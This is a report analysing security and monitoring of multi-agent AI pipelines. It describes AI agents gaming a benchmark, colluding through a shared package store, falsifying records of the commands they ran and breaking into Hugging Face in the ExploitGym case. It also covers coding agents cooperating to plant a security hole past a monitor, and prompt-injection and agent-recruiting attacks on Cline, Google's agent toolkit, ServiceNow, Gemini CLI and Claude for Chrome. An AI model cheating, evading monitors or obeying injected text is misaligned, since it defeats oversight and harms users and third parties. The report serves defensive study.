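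The study assumed that people would approve harmless actions and stop harmful ones, but Anthropic's test of permission prompts showed that real people may not. A mistaken endorsement can also do more damage than a mistaken approval. A developer who endorsed the troubleshooting page because it looked helpful would remove the protection from every later action based on that page.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that agents may have good reasons to follow outside documentation, and describes a narrower kind of endorsement that makes data trusted for one defined purpose. The upgrade team could endorse the publisher's release notes only for choosing the version and its configuration. The stranger's page would stay untrusted, and even the publisher's notes could not turn off the signature check.

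### Harms that labels miss

Labels record who influenced an action, so they are little help when the influence came from someone the system trusts. FIDES, CaMeL and Prudentia all assume that the user, the planner's model and the tools are trustworthy. The insider's request to clean up the firewall logs would pass every check because it comes from the user and has level 1. A dishonest worker description would also pass if the system treats descriptions as part of its own configuration. A malicious update from the library's real publisher would pass too if an attacker had taken over the publisher's account.

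To cover harmful requests, *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) labels what a request involves, such as reading passwords or sending data outside the company, instead of who made it. The labels follow the work from agent to agent, and the system holds back irreversible actions until it has checked the whole chain. Across four benchmarks, this reduced the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%, while completion of harmless tasks fell from about 95% to 91%. But a language model helps assign the labels, and attackers can try to deceive it. When the researchers disguised the harmful requests with known jailbreak techniques, 19% to 32% succeeded.

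Honest mistakes don't lower a label either. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked for a password change if there had been a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions from the planner, which changed the password because one of the amounts was large. The benchmark counted this as a success, but the planner was guessing, and the labels would also have allowed a wrong guess.

A compromised or misaligned agent is the hardest case. In the *ORBIT* experiments, the coder's standing instructions included secret orders to plant a security hole, and a labelling system would normally trust those instructions. A misaligned coder might have no such orders, only a goal it acquired in training. No web page or email would have influenced its harmful edit, so the software would have nothing to label as untrusted. To catch the edit, the team would still need a monitor that examines what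 the coder does, even when every input is trusted.

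## Can harm hide between agents that each look safe?

A monitor that examines everything the coder does can still miss harm that no single agent commits. Suppose a departing employee asks for a copy of the customer database, and the planner splits the request into two subtasks. The coder exports some tables as test data, and another agent that sends files to contractors sends an archive to the address in its instructions. Software teams routinely do both, so if the team has rated each role's risk and given each role its own monitor, every monitor may find nothing wrong.

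Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, call the deliberate form of this a decomposition attack. The attacker splits a harmful goal into smaller requests that achieve it only together. In a pipeline, the attacker may not have to split the goal, because the planner already divides tasks. PEAR's injection tests corrupt one message or one role at a time, so they offer little evidence about this problem.

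A better model behind the monitor doesn't necessarily help. Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, prove a limit for any monitor that sees one part at a time:

- Share of harmful parts flagged − share of harmless parts flagged ≤ ε

Here ε is the statistical distance between the harmful parts and ordinary traffic, from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (completely different). If ε is 0.03, a monitor that flags 2% of ordinary messages can flag at most 5% of the harmful parts. Splitting can leave clues in the parts, which makes ε larger. When it leaves none, the monitor has to examine the combined result in a form it can interpret.

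### How the arrangement of agents changes what they refuse

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tests how often a malicious user succeeds against 13 arrangements of agents. The arrangements vary in the agents' roles, which agents can communicate, and how much each can see of the others' work. The user gives the agents a harmful task and has no other access. The tasks come from three existing test sets: 100 harmful tasks in a browser, 160 requests for malicious code, and 44 harmful tasks on a desktop computer.

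Some arrangements used specialists, meaning workers that can perform only certain kinds of action, such as clicking or typing. In a chain, the specialists work in a fixed order without a planner. In a mesh, they also have no planner, but each sees the whole task and can hand work to any other. With GPT-4o, the agents completed these shares of the harmful tasks:

| Arrangement | Browser | Code | Desktop |
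|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Planner and one worker | 5% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Planner and two specialists | 38% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Planner and four specialists | 31% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The drop from 10% to 5% on browser tasks could be chance, but the rise to 38% is far too large to be. A developer who measured only usefulness would have missed the problem, because the single agent completed 39 of 42 harmless browser tasks and the team with two specialists completed 40.

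The arrangement also affected how early the agents refused. On browser tasks, the single agent refused 75% of harmful requests before doing anything, and a planner with one worker refused 94%. With two specialists, refusals at the planning stage fell to 40%, and the specialists refused only another 2% once work had begun. A specialist told only to click a certain button has little reason to refuse.

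That doesn't explain why the planner refused less often, since it still read the whole request. Hagag and colleagues suggest that planners working with specialists divide up tasks without assessing their safety. The specialists see too little to assess it, so no agent does. The experiment doesn't establish why the planner was less careful, but it shows that an agent can have all the relevant information and still fail to use it.

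On code tasks, more of the refusals came after planning. With two specialists, planning refusals fell from the single agent's 84.4% to 14.4%, but the workers refused another 35.6% of requests. A fragment of malicious code often reveals its purpose, unlike a mouse click. In the chain, the agents refused only 8.1% of requests during planning. Hagag and colleagues attribute this to the chain's order of design, coding, review and testing, which resembles normal engineering and makes a harmful request look like an ordinary specification by the time it reaches the coder.

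A team that reorganises its agents may therefore have to move its monitors too. For example, a team that relied on the planner's refusals would lose that protection by switching to a chain, even though it had removed nothing it considered a safeguard.

### Why no arrangement was safest everywhere

With four specialists, a central planner was the riskiest way to organise browser tasks but the safest way to organise code and desktop tasks. The division of tools may partly explain this. Each browser specialist had a single kind of action, while several code specialists could run Python, which Hagag and colleagues think may have given the system useful redundancy. The refusals don't fit that explanation well, because when the number of specialists rose from two to four, the workers refused slightly less often and planning refusals increased.

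Seeing the whole task seems to have helped the mesh on browser tasks, where its agents refused 78% of requests at the planning stage, but on code tasks they refused only 33%. Full shared memory reduced harmful completion in one of six combinations of arrangement and environment, increased it in two and had no consistent effect in three. An agent that sees more of the others' work may recognise the harm, but it may also become better at completing the task.

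Whether a central planner helps also depends on the type of attack. In TAMAS, a central planner helped against attacks hidden in retrieved material, perhaps by steering its workers back to the user's request. The same steering helps the attacker when the request itself is harmful.

Newer and better-trained models were much less sensitive to the arrangement. GPT-5.4 never completed more than 3% of the harmful browser tasks, and it completed none of the code tasks with a planner and 1.2% in a chain. The weaker Qwen3-VL completed 9% of the browser tasks alone and 40% with two specialists, while Llama 70B rose from 27% to 42%.

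Even for GPT-5.4, the completion rate misses harmful actions in unfinished tasks. When the planner gave a single worker a detailed list of steps, planning refusals on browser tasks fell from 93% to 61%, and in 25% of the tasks the agents took harmful actions without finishing. GPT-5.4 was also less safe on the desktop, where it completed 11.4% of the harmful tasks alone and 15.9% with a planner and one worker. That gap is only two tasks, so the higher overall rate on the desktop is more worrying.

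### Two agents that cooperate

*Architecture Matters* included no monitors. Hagag and colleagues added them in *ORBIT*, and one result suggests that a monitor that judges single actions can sometimes catch a harmful task even when it is divided among agents. When a planner directed browser agents running on Qwen3-235B, such a monitor cut the success rate of malicious requests from 36% to 10%. The monitor also read the agents' messages, and the planner's messages may have revealed a harmful purpose that was not visible in the workers' clicks.

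The monitor did much worse when two agents secretly worked together. In this test, several coding agents fixed different bugs in the same repository. Two of them were told to create a security hole together, coordinating only through comments and notes in the code. In one version, the first agent wrote a function that left out a safety check, and the second used the function without doing the check itself. A reviewer who saw only one of these edits might find it reasonable.

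| Defense | Success of one compromised agent | Success of two cooperating agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% |
| Warning in the agents' instructions | 64% | 40% |
| Monitor that judges single actions | 12% | 30% |
| Monitor that also reads the agent's history | 12% | 34% |
| Quarantined model | 48% | 24% |

Without a monitor, the lone agent succeeded more often than the pair, presumably because the two halves of the pair's attack have to fit together. With the monitor on, the pair succeeded more than twice as often as the lone agent. The monitor intervened repeatedly against the lone agent but blocked almost nothing in the pair's runs. None of the differences in the second column is large enough to rule out chance.

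These columns can be compared because both use GPT-5.4 and the same 50 sets of bugs. *ORBIT* also reports browser and malware tests, but those ran on other models, which the researchers chose because they were the most vulnerable. If a defense looks better in the browser than in the code repository, the difference in models may be the reason.

The monitor that read the agent's history kept a separate record for each agent, so it never saw the two halves together. *ORBIT* did not test a monitor that could, so the result does not establish that more context doesn't help. Both monitors also ran on GPT-5 Nano, and a stronger model might have detected that a safety check was missing from one agent's edit.

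The pair's attacks, like the lone agent's, followed fixed templates, and a pair that adapted might do better. But in another *ORBIT* test, agents that tried to collude over the assignment of software tasks gained no measurable advantage, even without a defense.

The monitor wrongly blocked actions in 28% of harmless tasks, but this did not measurably reduce the work completed. The quarantined model, which summarized each tool result before the acting agent could read it, lowered the completion rate on harmless tasks by 9.2 percentage points. It had the best result against the cooperating pair. After reading the transcripts, Hagag and colleagues hypothesized that its summaries may have dropped the notes the pair left for each other. A team that adopted the quarantined model for this purpose would complete fewer harmless tasks for a benefit that is still uncertain.

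### Harm without an attacker

Harm can also arise between agents that are all trying to do their jobs. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

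No program could meet both goals, so the experiment measured which one the agents sacrificed. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 people. Treating only those 27 would cost 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient.

The researchers compared one coding agent with a team of nine running on the same model. A manager, acting as planner, split the program into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders, who could not message each other. They ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On this task, the more capable models had larger gaps.

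Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group neglect a problem that each would have handled alone. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, the team did all three less often than the single agent. Across the five models, any team member noticed the harm in only about 27% of runs.

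Adjusting statistically for these three behaviours removed 84% of the average gap between teams and single agents. The researchers caution that this does not prove the behaviours caused the gap, because they observed the behaviours and did not assign them. A coder that finishes its own module has done what the manager asked, and the mistake appears only when somebody runs all eight modules together.

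Telling coders to take more initiative is risky, because the agent that deleted branches its user wanted to keep was also taking initiative. Designers usually want workers to stay within their assignments, but then no worker is responsible for problems that fall between assignments.

### Naming a safety lead

Srinivasan and colleagues tried the most obvious fixes, but none consistently closed the gap. They had coders review each other's modules, assigned separate reviewers, and made the manager review everything. In some versions, the reviewers had to consider the safety of the whole system. The researchers also told every coder that it was personally responsible for the system's safety.

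Naming one coder as safety lead did better. The manager made this agent responsible for the safety of the finished program and let it edit any file. In another version, the manager wrote a document stating the system's safety requirements before dividing up the work. The table shows the average gain over the ordinary team across five models, in percentage points. The second column comes from a similar experiment with a news recommender, where the safety score was the share of the top 50 articles that were not misinformation.

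| Change | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles that were not misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

On the sepsis task, adding a safety lead recovered all of the average loss from using a team, although it did not help Opus 4.1. On the recommender, a lead made almost no difference. Testing, noticing and fixing explained only 16% of the gap on that task, so diffusion of responsibility was at most a small part of the problem. Combining a lead with a document was the most dependable choice on both tasks. The document did not make agents test more often, and it seems to have worked by making them more cautious in their own modules.

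Better safety scores usually came with a higher cost per patient, because a program can catch more sepsis by treating more people. The study also used only Claude models. But the failed reviews are relevant to any scheme that checks agents one by one, because even reviewers told to consider the whole system approved one module at a time.

Unlike a monitor, a safety lead has both the duty and the permission to repair what it finds. That permission is a risk in a pipeline exposed to hostile content, because an agent that can edit every file would be a better target than any of the coders it supervises. The team would therefore have to watch it closely.

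### What a monitor of the whole pipeline adds

The best evidence for combining records from several agents comes from a different setting, in which attackers spread a hacking task across many user accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) studied these attacks in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. Their monitor scores each request, groups it with similar requests from other accounts, and has a language model read the requests in each suspicious group together.

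With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the combined monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks and refused 1.47% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 55% at the same false alarm rate. When the ratio was ten to one, the combined monitor caught 81% to 87% and the standard one caught 75%, at roughly similar false alarm rates. About 99% of requests had almost no extra delay, because the second model read so few of them.

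These gains are moderate, and they shrink as harmless traffic grows. A pipeline may be easier to monitor because the company that runs it already knows which agents are working on the same task, so its monitor would not have to search thousands of accounts for related pieces. None of these studies measured how much that helps.

The company has to collect the records in one place. Nguyen and colleagues warn that splitting a task among agents without central records leaves gaps in monitoring. For example, the agent carrying out an action may be unable to see whether another agent has checked that the action is safe. Separate logs can also obscure the order of events.

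What the monitor should read depends on the harm. Pramod and colleagues suggest that the planner's record is the natural place to watch in a system with several agents. That record would work well for the stolen database, since it contains the employee's request and both subtasks. It would be much less useful against *ORBIT*'s cooperating coders, who would report two successful bug fixes to the planner. To catch them, the monitor would need to read their edits side by side or examine the finished code. Catching the harm in the sepsis program required somebody to run it.

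### What it costs

Monitoring the whole pipeline can require much more reading than judging each action alone. Suppose the upgrade team's 20,000 weekly actions come from 200 tasks of 100 actions each. A monitor that judges each action alone reads 100 actions per task. One that rereads the full record after every action reads 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050. Rereading the record after every 25 actions reduces the total to 250, but a harmful action may take effect before the next check.

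Current monitors often raise alarms at the wrong time, even when they can detect an attack. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor designs on records of a single agent. On split tasks, their recommended approach scored 0.95 at separating harmful records from harmless ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But all the monitors were poor at raising the first alarm in the useful window between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attack. An alarm before that window interrupts work that may be innocent, while one after it is useful only for investigation.

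Judging whole tasks also produces fewer false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 2%, judging 200 tasks a week produces four, compared with 400 from judging every action, though the rate might well differ for whole tasks. But each alarm would require someone to read the work of several agents, and blocking a task is more disruptive than blocking one command.

A monitor that reads more is exposed to more text that an attacker may have written. When Brown and colleagues invited testers to attack their system, some planted false approvals to influence the model that read across accounts. The model caught 528 of 644 such sessions (82%). A pipeline monitor could reduce this exposure by reading the user's request, the subtasks and the actions but not web pages, much as Anthropic's classifier does, though it would lose some evidence of where an idea came from.

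Monitoring the coder's individual actions worked well against a lone compromised agent, so most pipelines should probably keep doing it and also check the combined work at a few points where the harm would be hard to undo. With the customer database, that point is just before the archive leaves the company. The monitor would need to see the employee's request, the coder's export and the outside address together.

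## What do security incidents show about which role failed?

In an experiment, researchers decide where the attack enters the pipeline. Incidents are messier, but they show which agents someone managed to reach. The table lists seven incidents from November 2025 to October 2026. Two were real attacks. In four, researchers broke a real product, or a copy of one, to show that an attacker could. In the remaining one, agents at OpenAI left their test environment and broke into another company.

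| Case | Where the harm entered | Which agent acted | Oversight at the time | Would stricter oversight have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline (real attack) | Probably the agent that sorts bug reports | The same agent, then ordinary release software | Agent: shell commands ran without approval. Releases: a person approved them | Probably, with a rule against installing software in that role |
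| Binance (real attack) | An employee's hijacked computer | An internal AI tool, role unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google's agent toolkit (demonstration) | Public agent that sorts proposed code changes | Agent reserved for trusted people | First agent: few tools, but free to comment. Second: obeyed only trusted accounts | Yes, with a check on the first agent's comments |
| ServiceNow (demonstration) | Agent that sorts support tickets | Agent that edits records | Injection protection on, but edits ran without approval | Probably, if a person read each edit before approving it |
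| Gemini CLI (demonstration) | Agent that reads public bug reports | The same agent | Tools ran automatically, with secrets in reach | Possibly, but removing the secrets would have been safer |
| Claude for Chrome (demonstration) | Another browser extension, posing as the user | The browser agent | Depends on the user's settings | Approval makes the attack visible |
| Hugging Face break-in (agents left a test) | The agents' own decisions, spread by messages | About 700 agents with the same assigned role | Outside the investigators' scope | Not by role, but a check on the shared channel might have |

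The last column is a judgement, because nobody has rerun these incidents with a stricter monitor in place.

### Real attacks: Cline and Binance

Cline is an open-source coding tool with about five million installations. In December 2025 its developers added an agent, running on Claude, to sort bug reports on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent that read it could run shell commands.

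According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the agent could read the code and edit bug reports but could not change the product. However, it shared a store of temporary files with the software that built Cline's nightly test releases, and that software held the passwords for publishing new versions. An attacker who controlled the agent could leave tampered files in the store for the release software to use.

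The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January. Khan (2026) writes in *Clinejection* that the agent obeyed planted instructions in every test on a copy of the repository. Cline took no action for 39 days, until Khan published the flaw. The developers then removed the agent within half an hour, but when they replaced the passwords used for publishing, they deleted the wrong one.

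On 17 February someone used the surviving password to release a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate agent with full access to the user's computer. The release stayed available for about eight hours, and *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline found no other change in the release, but the attacker could have done far more damage.

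Khan could not establish how the attacker first got in, and says only that the bug-report agent was the most obvious route. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* is more definite, stating that the attacker came across Khan's test before Khan announced it and exploited the same agent.

If so, the failure was in a role that few teams would rank as dangerous. A general monitor for shell commands might not have helped. In Khan's tests the agent installed a package, which coding agents do routinely, and the harmful code was inside the package, where the model could not inspect it. A rule written for this role would have worked better, because an agent that sorts bug reports has no reason to install anything. Khan first recommends a simpler fix, which is to remove the agent's shell and its tools for writing files.

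Cline did have strict oversight at the end of the process, where a maintainer (one of the people who run the project) had to approve each production release. But the stolen password let the attacker publish directly, without that approval. Khan, watching from outside, noticed that nightly builds had failed in a way that suggested tampering between 31 January and 3 February, two weeks before the rogue release. The release software was ordinary automation, so a team that monitored only its agents would have missed those failures.

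The theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, was far bigger but offers much less evidence about roles. Hackers took $6.3 billion on 29 October 2026. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) gives the company's account. In June an engineer downloaded a tampered tool. Binance replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the attackers had learned who worked on its wallets, which hold and move the currency. In September a second engineer downloaded malicious code after an interview for a fake job. On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the computers of two wallet developers.

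The account does not describe the AI tool's job, its permissions or any monitoring of it. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs a company that sells protection for video calls, considers the tool the only new element of the case. The other steps, which included reused passwords and an overly broad permission to deploy software, did not need AI.

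Whatever the tool was, its monitor would have had trouble telling the attacker from the engineer, because the attacker controlled the engineer's computer. Asking the user to confirm a risky action would not have helped, because the attacker could have confirmed it. Approval by a second person might have worked. So might a monitor that compared each action with this engineer's normal use of the tool, although engineers often do new things.

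The transfers themselves set off Binance's alarm that day. The first withdrawals took four minutes, and money was still leaving nearly four hours later. The late alarm was still useful, because Binance froze about $2.85 billion, but it could not reverse the remaining transfers.

### Demonstrations in which one agent recruits another

In mid-2026, two kinds of agent operated in the public repository for Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents. One sorted code changes proposed by outsiders and could only read, label and comment on them. The other could do more, but responded only when someone the project trusted mentioned it in a comment.

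The weak point was the sorting agent's account. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) explains that the account had trusted contributor status. If an outsider could get the sorting agent to write a comment that called the second agent, the second agent would treat the comment as an instruction from a trusted contributor.

Someone had already made the real sorting agent repeat a planted phrase, so Lisichkin only had to find out whether the second agent would respond. In a private copy of the setup, the sorting agent at first ignored the planted request because its instructions told it to follow the project's guidelines for contributors. It complied when Lisichkin presented the request as a step in those guidelines. The second agent then started work, and it had access to a shell because its settings didn't limit its tools.

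With that access, an attacker could have edited other people's comments and posted approvals, making it look as though a person had requested a review and the agent had approved a malicious change. Google paid no reward for the report because a maintainer would still have had to accept the change, but it tightened the repository's security. Lisichkin agrees that required human review was one of the controls that kept the repository safe.

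Soon after the discovery, Google added another pair of agents with the same weakness. One analysed any bug report an outsider filed. The other wrote code to fix the bug when a trusted account requested it, and the first agent's account was trusted. A check limited the second agent's commands to two programs, but Lisichkin found three ways around it: the two programs could start others, the check ignored the agent's tools for writing files, and the programs already carried the project's credentials. Anyone who filed a bug report could therefore have run commands on a machine that held passwords for Google's cloud service. It is not publicly known how much access those passwords would have given.

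In both versions, a simple check that held any comment calling another agent would probably have been enough for the weaker agent. A check on the stronger agent would have needed more information, because the order came from a trusted account and only the original proposal showed that an outsider had written it. Both checks would have mattered less if the sorting agent had used a separate bot account, which Lisichkin's company, Pillar Security, says could have prevented most of the attack, according to Antipov's *«Агент против агента»* (2026). Google deleted the vulnerable workflows, according to OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026).

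Pillar calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. Whether it was the first depends on what counts, because AppOmni, which sells security monitoring for business software, had demonstrated a very similar exploit nine months earlier. AppOmni targeted ServiceNow, a platform companies use to handle support tickets and internal requests.

Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, gave an administrator two of ServiceNow's standard agents. One reads and sorts support tickets, and the other can read, create and change records. A user with very few rights then filed a ticket containing instructions for any agent that read it to copy in the contents of another ticket, which this user could not open, and to find a more capable agent if it could not do this alone. When the administrator ran the sorting agent on the user's ticket, the agent recruited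 the record-editing agent, which copied the confidential text to where the user could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

The attack entered through the sorting agent, but two default settings made it possible. Agents on the same channel automatically join one team and can find one another, and each works with the rights of the person who started the task. The record-editing agent therefore had an administrator's rights while it followed instructions written by a stranger. The orchestrator, a background component that acted as the planner, chose this agent as the most suitable for the job, so it passed the attack on even though it delegated sensibly.

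ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it clarified its documentation. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Costello's reply that the finding is alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI".

AppOmni says such attacks succeed only when tools run without supervision, and recommends human approval for any tool that changes records or sends email. An attentive administrator would probably notice that sorting one ticket had led to a request to copy another, but Claude Code's users approved dangerous commands so readily that the administrator might not be paying attention either. AppOmni also recommends putting harmless agents and powerful ones in separate teams, which would work even if nobody was paying attention. Its remaining recommendation is real-time monitoring of agents, which AppOmni sells.

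### Demonstrations with a single agent

Many of the best-known incidents involve only one agent. In April 2026, Pillar showed that one public bug report could compromise a very popular software project through Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The agent read text from strangers, ran tools on a machine that held secrets, and could send data out. Google issued emergency updates eight days after the disclosure process began.

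LUPID's *Trust Issues was a privilege bug, not a prompt bug* (2026) blames what the agent was able to do rather than the text that misled it. LUPID is promoting its own control layer for agents, but the argument fits the facts. The team had only one agent, so it could not have moved its monitoring to a riskier role, but it could have created a second role so that the agent reading the bug reports never had the secrets.

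*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a July demonstration by Manifold Security of a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. The agent has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but it did not check that a click came from a person. Another extension in the same browser could fake a click and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar.

No hostile web page was involved, so a scan for injected instructions would have found nothing. A monitor that compared the action with the user's request would have found a match, because the request itself was forged. For the same reason, a system that labels content by origin would have given the fake click the user's level of trust. Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default and critical when the user had turned on "Act without asking", because the agent then read the data silently. This is the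 one case in which the published account compares two levels of oversight, and the stricter one helped by giving the user a chance to notice.

### Why do agents that sort reports appear so often?

Six of the seven cases had an attacker, and in four of those the attack entered, or probably entered, through an agent that reads reports, tickets or proposals written by other people. These agents are highly exposed because their whole purpose is to read what strangers write, even though none of their jobs sounds risky. In the GitHub cases, they also started automatically, with no one watching.

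Watching sorting agents most closely is probably good advice for open-source projects, but these cases are a poor sample of agent pipelines in general. Antipov points out that the files describing Google's workflows were public, so an attacker could study how the agents were connected. Security researchers can do the same. An automated search led Lisichkin to the first vulnerable workflow, and Khan notes that Aikido had already published the misconfiguration pattern that Cline used. A bank's internal pipeline could have the same flaw for years without any outsider seeing it.

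All four demonstrations also came from security companies, two of them from Pillar. Such companies have good reason to look for striking failures and little reason to publish tests in which a monitor worked. Nobody has reported how many sorting agents run without trouble, so the cases don't give a failure rate for that role or any other. Binance did report that it detected and stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026, but that count doesn't show whether an AI tool was involved in any of them.

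Subtler failures are even less likely to appear in incident reports. If a summarizer drops a warning and the planner then makes a bad decision, the team may record a failed upgrade and never open a security investigation. A rogue release or a missing $6.3 billion is much harder to overlook. Incident reports are therefore weak evidence about roles whose mistakes look like ordinary poor work, which may include the summarizer and the planner.

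The cases are better evidence about how a weak role becomes dangerous. Cline's agent shared files with the release software, Google's had a trusted person's account, and ServiceNow's could call a more powerful agent. In each case somebody had limited the agent's tools or duties, and the damage came through a connection that those limits did not cover. A team that ranked these agents' risk by role name would have put them near the bottom. To rank them properly, it would have had to trace what each agent's output could trigger, including in software that was not an agent.

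### Did role matter among 1,200 agents?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit a known flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what they did instead. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

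Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat, noticed traces of one another in the software package store they all shared, and started using it to exchange messages and files. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 of these in roughly five days.

The agents had a universal cheat within four hours, according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), and METR believes it would have worked. But the agents wrongly assumed that the scoring system would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the string improperly. They spent the next few days trying to learn how the scoring worked and how to fool it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, hoping to find clues there.

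OpenAI had given all these agents the same kind of job, so a monitor that varied its strictness by assigned role would have treated them alike. But the agents developed different roles on their own. One became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through others. It often appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks.

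Close monitoring of that agent could have exposed much of the scheme. But nothing at launch distinguished it from the others, and the attack did not depend on it. By 11 July, when the agents got into Hugging Face, that agent's share of the assignments had fallen to about 5% as other coordinators became active. A different agent had found working credentials and then a way in. A third ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers and later coordinated much of the attack.

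One piece of evidence suggests coordinators did matter. Early on 12 July a large group of runs ended, including those of every central coordinator METR identified, and the attack subsided. But many ordinary participants stopped at the same time, and the break-in had produced nothing useful about the scoring. The effect of losing the coordinators can't be separated from the effects of these two other factors.

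Other differences between the agents seem to have mattered more than role. Many had a motive because their task was impossible, and the main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. Access to the board may have mattered most. Of 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90% joined in, even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. These agents were not a random sample, since many had gone looking for a way to cheat. Still, a designer who wanted to stop the attack would have done better to inspect the package store than to pick out particular agents, because the agents communicated through the store and needed only permission to install packages to post there.

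Monitoring each agent separately would have had some success too. In their reasoning, the text a model writes before it acts, the agents were often frank about what they were doing. Their records of actions were less reliable. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had made it look as though it ran one command when it had run another. All the falsified entries METR found were small tests, but its automated search missed some and may have missed others. METR did not see the agents show any interest in altering their reasoning. A monitor that excludes the agents' reasoning, as Anthropic's classifier does, would therefore have missed the most revealing evidence here.

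It remains unclear whether any monitor raised an alarm during the attack. METR had argued that such investigations should establish which safeguards were active, as The Decoder reported, but its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. Even without that question, METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in API credits over six days, or roughly $300 for each of some 1,300 transcripts, although part of that went on experiments. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

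## Where should a limited monitoring budget go?

METR's $400,000 paid for a single investigation after the event. A team that monitors a running pipeline pays for every check, and nearly all the checks are of harmless actions. Most teams can't afford the strictest settings for every agent, so they have to choose which to watch less closely.

### What strictness costs

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, though the share varies a lot between workloads. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each step and pass only suspicious cases to slower investigators that use more computing power, so the share is presumably lower than it would be if every check were thorough. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on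 its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the figure reflects internal research, so a company with a customer-service pipeline might need a very different share.

Checks also take time. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its system detects something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and should pause the activity if they can't. That may be fast enough for a long training run, but a check meant to block a coder's command has to make the coder wait.

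In *MAS-Shield*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much defenses add to the running time of groups of six agents. With no attacker present, a defense based on majority voting lengthened runs by 48.0% on average. Their own system, which gives most messages only a quick check, lengthened them by 13.9%.

A false alarm does little harm if the agent can recover without help, as agents mostly did in the *ORBIT* tests. It is a bigger problem when a person has to investigate it. If someone on the upgrade team spends three minutes on each of the 400 false alarms in an ordinary week, that takes 20 hours, or half of one person's job. Automatic reviewers save much of this time. In the sample from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 actions would have needed a person's approval, but with Auto-review the agent stopped to ask the user only three times.

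People who receive too many approval requests stop reading them or switch them off. Claude Code's users approve nearly every permission prompt they see, and Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A team that requires approval for every command its coding agent runs could therefore end up with less oversight than before, because one busy developer can write a broad rule that turns off the prompts.

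Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, versus 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Still, the difference is in the same direction as in Anthropic's test with planted commands.

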